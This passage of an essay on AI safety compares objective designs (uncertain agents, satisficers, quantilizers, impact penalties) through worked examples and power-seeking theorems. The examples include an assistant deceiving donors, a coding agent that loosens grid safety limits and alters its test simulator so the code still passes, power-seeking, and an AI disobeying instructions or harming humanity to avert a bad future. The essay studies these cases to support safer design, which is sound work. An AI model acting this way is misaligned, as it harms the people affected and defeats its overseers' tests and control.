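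There is early evidence that training can produce this kind of caution. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the small language model Qwen3-8B on choices between low-stakes gambles and tested it with astronomical stakes. The untrained model chose a safe "Cooperate" option 2.45 percent of the time. This rose to about 65 percent after training on example answers, 67 percent with a method they call tie training, and 46 percent after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Even the best method left about a third of the choices unsafe, and answers to questions about gambles are only weak evidence of what an AI would do with a real chance to take over.

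An expected utility maximizer can still care almost exclusively about the worst case. Forethought imagines an AI with the same curve that values blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. For this AI, 2,000 red paperclips have a utility of about −485 million, while the utility of blue ones never exceeds 1, however many there are. It would turn down a nearly certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Forethought therefore advises against giving this curve to an AI whose only goal is human welfare. Such an AI might disobey instructions that slightly raise the risk of a terrible future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent one.

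### Averaging or guarding against the worst

Designers could use a similar curve to make an agent cautious about its objective. In the lava example, the shortcut is worth 11 or −9. If the robot applies $1-e^{-0.1u}$ to each value before averaging, these become 0.67 and −1.46, for an average of −0.40. The detour still scores 0, so the robot avoids the lava while maximizing an expected value. But suppose the robot knows a person's utilities, and she faces an even chance of 11 or −9. The robot would refuse the gamble on her behalf even though she would accept it, because her utilities already reflect her attitude to risk and the curve adds more caution.

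A worst-case rule makes a bigger change. In the holiday example, the mountains are worth 10 to a hiker and 0 to a museum-goer, and the city is worth 0 to the hiker and 10 to the museum-goer. An agent that judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the two candidates scores both destinations at 0. A coin toss between them has an expected utility of 5 for either traveler, so the agent prefers the coin toss. Taylor's agent chooses at random for the same reason. Preferring the coin toss to both destinations violates the independence axiom. An expected utility maximizer could never have this preference, because the value of a coin toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes and can't be higher than both.

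The agent could instead take the minimum for each outcome separately, much as the Lavaland robot did at each step. The coin toss would then score 0 as well, and the agent would act like a fixed-objective agent with a pessimistic utility function. But that function is not the average of the candidates, so the agent would no longer maximize expected utility according to its own beliefs.

Averaging over objectives therefore refines expected utility maximization, while guarding against the worst objective replaces it with a different rule. Designers who use the second rule must decide which objectives the agent should consider at all. Suppose they add a candidate with a probability of one in a million that rates the detour at −100 and the shortcut at 0. This would barely affect a robot that averages over objectives, but a robot that guards against every candidate would take the shortcut and drive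 into the lava.

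## The same decision put to each agent

The designs are easier to compare when they all face one decision. Suppose a charity tells an AI assistant to raise donations, and the assistant has four options, with these invented numbers:

| Option | Proxy utility | True utility if honesty matters | Chance that staff would choose it | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 30% | 0 |
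| Send a mailing | 4 | 4 | 50% | 1 |
| Run a targeted campaign | 8 | 7 | 19% | 2 |
| Deceive donors | 20 | −100 | 1% | 30 |

If the charity doesn't care about honesty, the proxy utilities are the true ones.

### What each agent does

A fixed-objective agent deceives donors, since 20 is the highest proxy utility.

An uncertain agent gives probability $p$ to honesty mattering. The campaign has an expected utility of $8-p$, and deception has $20-120p$. If the agent can't ask, it deceives donors when $p$ is below 12/119, or about 0.10, and otherwise runs the campaign. If it can get a reliable answer from the charity without losing any utility by asking, it can run the campaign when honesty matters and deceive donors when it doesn't, for an expected utility of $20-13p$. This is more than it can expect without asking for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. When $p$ is 0.5, asking raises its expected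 utility from 7.5 to 13.5. When $p$ is 0.01, the gain is only 1.07, so the agent would deceive donors without consulting anyone if asking reduced its utility by more than that.

This agent also deceives donors if the charity tells it that honesty doesn't matter. It is learning the charity's preferences, so it protects donors only as far as the charity wants it to.

A satisficer with a threshold of 6 accepts both the campaign and deception. If it picks between them at random, it deceives half the time. Lowering the threshold to 4 makes the mailing acceptable too, but does not rule out deception. A target range of 6 to 10 would exclude deception for the same reason that a range excluded the crash in the railway example.

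A 0.2-quantilizer samples from the top 20 percent of the staff's probability. Deception accounts for 1 percentage point of this and the campaign for 19, so the agent deceives 5 percent of the time and runs the campaign 95 percent of the time. If honesty matters, its expected true utility is 1.65, which is worse than the 2.33 from imitating the staff. A $q$ of 0.2 is too low for this problem. With $q=0.7$, the agent would mostly send mailings, and its expected true utility would be 3.33, the highest that any $q$ can achieve.

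The penalized agent scores the four options at 0, $4-\lambda$, $8-2\lambda$ and $20-30\lambda$. It runs the campaign when $\lambda$ is between about 0.43 and 4, deceives donors when $\lambda$ is lower, and does nothing when it is higher. Designers who started with a high $\lambda$ and lowered it gradually would see the agent run the campaign well before it deceived donors.

| Agent | Utility if honesty matters | Utility if it doesn't |
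|---|---|---|
| Fixed-objective agent | −100 | 20 |
| Uncertain agent that can ask | 7 | 20 |
| Uncertain agent that can't ask, $p=0.5$ | 7 | 8 |
| Satisficer choosing at random | −46.5 | 14 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 1.65 | 8.6 |
| Penalized agent, $\lambda=1$ | 7 | 8 |

The uncertain agent that can ask does best in both columns, but it is also the only one that gets to hear the answer.

### One fault at a time

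Suppose the designers never thought of honesty, so the uncertain agent's prior gives zero probability to utility functions that value it. Deception is then worth 20 under every utility function the agent considers. The agent may still ask the charity about other things, such as whether donors prefer letters or phone calls, but it has no reason to ask about deception. Even a prior probability of 0.001 that honesty matters would have made a free question about it worth asking.

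The quantilizer's choice depends on how the staff behave. Suppose they are under pressure to meet targets and choose the four options with probabilities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20. Deception now makes up the whole top fifth, so the 0.2-quantilizer always deceives donors.

The staff's behavior can mislead the uncertain agent too. Suppose it starts with $p=0.5$ and believes that staff deceive donors 1 percent of the time if honesty matters to the charity and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. After seeing one deception, it lowers $p$ to about 0.05 and, if it can't ask, deceives donors itself. It errs by treating what staff do under pressure as evidence of what the charity wants.

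Suppose the penalized agent's impact measure gives deception an impact of 2 instead of 30. This is an easy mistake, because a dishonest letter uses the same paper and postage as an honest one. Deception then scores $20-2\lambda$, which is always 12 more than the campaign, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the agent run the campaign. It deceives donors when $\lambda$ is below 10 and does nothing when $\lambda$ is above 10.

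If honesty does matter, the agents deceive donors this often:

| Agent | No fault | Honesty missing from the prior | Deception common among staff | Deception has impact 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-objective agent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uncertain agent that can ask | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Uncertain agent that can't ask | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Satisficer choosing at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
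| 0.2-quantilizer | 5% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Penalized agent, $\lambda=1$ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Different agents fail because of different faults, so designers might combine the methods. A quantilizer could rank the options by the uncertain agent's expected utilities instead of the proxy. With $p=0.5$, deception scores −40 and comes last, so the agent never picks it. If honesty is missing from the prior, the agent still deceives only 5 percent of the time. But one cause can produce both faults, which weakens this protection. If staff often deceive donors, an agent that learns from them may conclude that honesty doesn't matter, and its base distribution, which comes from the same staff, will also contain frequent deception.

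### Power-seeking without maximizing

The donation example uses illustrative numbers, but some theorems apply to whole classes of agents. In 2021 Turner and several colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. Here "most" means a majority of the ways to assign any given list of utilities to the possible outcomes.

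In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show that the result doesn't depend on maximizing. In their Pac-Man example, the player is killed by a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximizer survives in four of the six orders. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random from the outcomes that reach it. In two of the orders, dying is worth 0 and the satisficer always survives. In the other four, dying and one kind of fruit are both acceptable, so it survives half the time. On average it survives two-thirds of the time, as often as the maximizer. An agent that *minimized* utility would also survive in four of the six orders.

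All these agents give the same answer because their rules depend only on how much each outcome is worth. When every ordering of the three outcomes has equal weight, each outcome is chosen in a third of the orderings, and two of the three outcomes require survival.

Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of a finite set of options. It has two main conditions. First, the larger set of options must contain $n$ copies of the smaller one, meaning there are $n$ separate ways to turn the smaller set into part of the larger by swapping the labels of outcomes. Second, these swaps must leave the full set of available options unchanged. Then the assignments that make the agent more likely to choose from the larger set outnumber those that do the reverse by at least $n$ to 1. For quantilizers, Turner and Tadepalli also assume a uniform base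 distribution over the options.

Suppose that deceiving donors would raise enough money for the assistant to bring about any one of ten outcomes, while each of the other three options leads to a single outcome. Across all assignments of utilities to these 13 outcomes, a maximizer deceives donors 77 percent of the time (10 in 13). The random satisficer and a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution also average 77 percent. But a 0.2-quantilizer based on the original staff deceives donors at most 5 percent of the time under any assignment, because the ten outcomes have a combined base probability of 1 percent.

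The theorem doesn't cover the penalized agent either, since its choice also depends on impact. If all ten outcomes of deception have an impact of 30 and $\lambda$ is 1, no assignment of utilities between 0 and 20 makes the agent deceive donors. An uncertain agent that expects to learn nothing more maximizes an average utility function, so the theorem applies to it. The theorem is less informative if the agent expects people to correct it. Such an agent has reason to defer because what people do is connected to what it values, and reassigning utilities at random breaks that connection.

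For trained systems, changing the reward must also be able to change what the agent ends up doing. Turner and Tadepalli call this retargetability, and illustrate it with the game Montezuma's Revenge. There are far more possible screens outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that could reach any screen would leave the room under most reward functions. But DQN, an early deep-learning method, explores too poorly to leave, whatever the reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. The theorem concerns agents that select an outcome and can bring it about, so an agent that acts at random isn't a counterexample, just as someone who turns a steering wheel at random isn't driving to a randomly chosen destination.

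### Whether the counting argument predicts anything

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that the 2021 theorem gives little reason to expect AI systems to disempower humanity, and that much of his criticism should carry over to later theorems that build on it. "Power" in the theorem means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wants to save whales seeks power in this sense. An agent that finds power useful also won't necessarily do anything to get it. Thorstad, for example, has uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it.

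Thorstad's most interesting objection is to how the theorem counts outcomes. An agent usually has only one way to be shut down and many ways to keep running. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there, which would make the shutdown problem easy to solve. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, but that would mean the number of states was already a poor guide to the agent's behavior.

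The donation example has the same weakness. Dividing "do nothing" into a hundred slightly different ways of doing nothing produces 112 outcomes and lowers the average rate of deception from 77 percent to 9 percent, even though nothing about the charity has changed.

Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, so reordering those values doesn't predict what it will do. To get a prediction, one would have to show that training could easily have produced the other orders. This seems right, so designers can't use the theorem to estimate how likely an assistant is to seek power. The theorem does show that choosing at random among good-enough outcomes doesn't protect against power-seeking if most of those outcomes require power. Designers need some other reason to expect the agent to choose an outcome that doesn't require it.

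Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will have such badly wrong goals. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it would do. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) had already answered a similar argument by noting that an AI may know what people want without being motivated to do it. The dissertation includes his impact penalty and his power-seeking theorems, but Turner says it offers no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

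### How much designers would have to say

Marklund and colleagues instead ask how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely.

One definition of catastrophe compares two robots. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network has no information about the world or about what people want, so it falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward function has no more information about what people want, but it can rearrange the world. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the values of these two robots' results.

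A more realistic example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its objective rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the code still passes. These changes make a disastrous blackout much more likely. Designers could correct either fault once they knew about it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

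The theorem gives a minimum for $I(r^*;\hat r)$, the number of bits of information that the proxy $\hat r$ contains about the true reward function $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{\epsilon}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-\epsilon}\right]$$

Here $V$ is the safety threshold, and $\epsilon$ is roughly the value of optimizing an unrelated objective (its mean plus half its standard deviation). $p_{\text{att}}$ is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The bracketed term reflects how hard it is to identify an acceptable outcome. Dividing by $p_{\text{att}}$ reflects the need for alternatives, since any given outcome may be impossible.

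With $V=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the bracket is about 4 bits. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the designers must convey at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the theorem shows what would make a safe objective impractical to specify, but doesn't establish that specifying one is impractical.

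The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. Human values aren't independent in this way. In the donation example, learning the single bit that honesty matters raises the result from −100 to 7, and the same bit would help with many other decisions. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the information required could still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

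Part of the proof replaces the designers' proxy with the average of the true reward functions that the proxy leaves possible, weighted by their probabilities. Under the theorem's assumptions, this replacement never makes the expected result worse, but even an agent that averages perfectly over its uncertainty still needs the same minimum amount of information if all of it must arrive in advance. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that can keep asking questions.

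Their companion theorem shows that moderate optimization beats complete ignorance with some proxy, but not necessarily with every proxy. The proof uses a proxy whose errors are random noise unrelated to the true rewards, whereas in the donation example the largest error is on the worst option. Suppose honesty matters and an agent starts from the staff's probabilities, with a penalty for straying from them like the one developers use for language models. Even the slightest pressure toward the proxy lowers the agent's expected true utility below the imitator's 2.33, because the pressure raises the probability of deception faster than that of any other option. A quantilizer improves at first as $q$ falls from 1, because it begins by dropping "do nothing" and makes the other three options more likely in equal proportion.

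### Errors that a test can miss

The railway example showed how an agent can pass a test of its values and still choose the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues also consider the case where people regard some outcomes as perfect. If 10 of 100 states are perfect and people's function takes at least three different values, a fully catastrophic function can pass only if the test allows errors in at least 11 states. The function has to be wrong about all 10 perfect states and the worst one, because otherwise an optimizer might choose a perfect state.

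The result is worse when the world varies continuously. Suppose the designers sample states at random and approve an agent if the probability that its values differ from theirs by more than $\alpha$ is below $\beta$. However small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, some utility function passes the test and has its maximum at the state people like least. It can match people's values almost everywhere and have one narrow spike at that state, which a strong enough maximizer will find.

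Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such a function is unnatural. As in the railway example, the theorem doesn't give the probability that training would produce one.

They suggest quantilizers as one way forward, which a short calculation supports. Suppose the base distribution gives states the same probabilities as the designers' test. The states where the agent is badly wrong then have a total probability below $\beta$, so a quantilizer reaches one with a probability below $\beta/q$. If $\beta$ is 0.001 and $q$ is 0.1, the chance is less than 1 percent, however high the spike is. The test therefore provides a guarantee for a quantilizer that it doesn't provide for a maximizer. This guarantee no longer holds if the designers tested the agent on ordinary situations and the quantilizer draws from unusual ones.

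An agent can also do badly when its objective includes everything people care about. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can serve many cheap meals or fewer good ones. They prove that any combination on the frontier, where improving one quantity means giving up some of the other, is nearly optimal for some function that increases with both. One such combination is serving as many meals as possible with no concern for satisfaction.

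Objective uncertainty handles this kind of error well. Suppose people value two quantities at $2a+b$, the designers write $a+2b$, and resources limit the agent to $a^2+b^2\le100$. An agent that maximizes the designers' function achieves a true value of 17.9, out of a possible 22.4. An agent that gives the two functions equal probability chooses equal amounts of $a$ and $b$ and achieves 21.2, without asking anyone. The compromise is good under either function because both place some value on each quantity.
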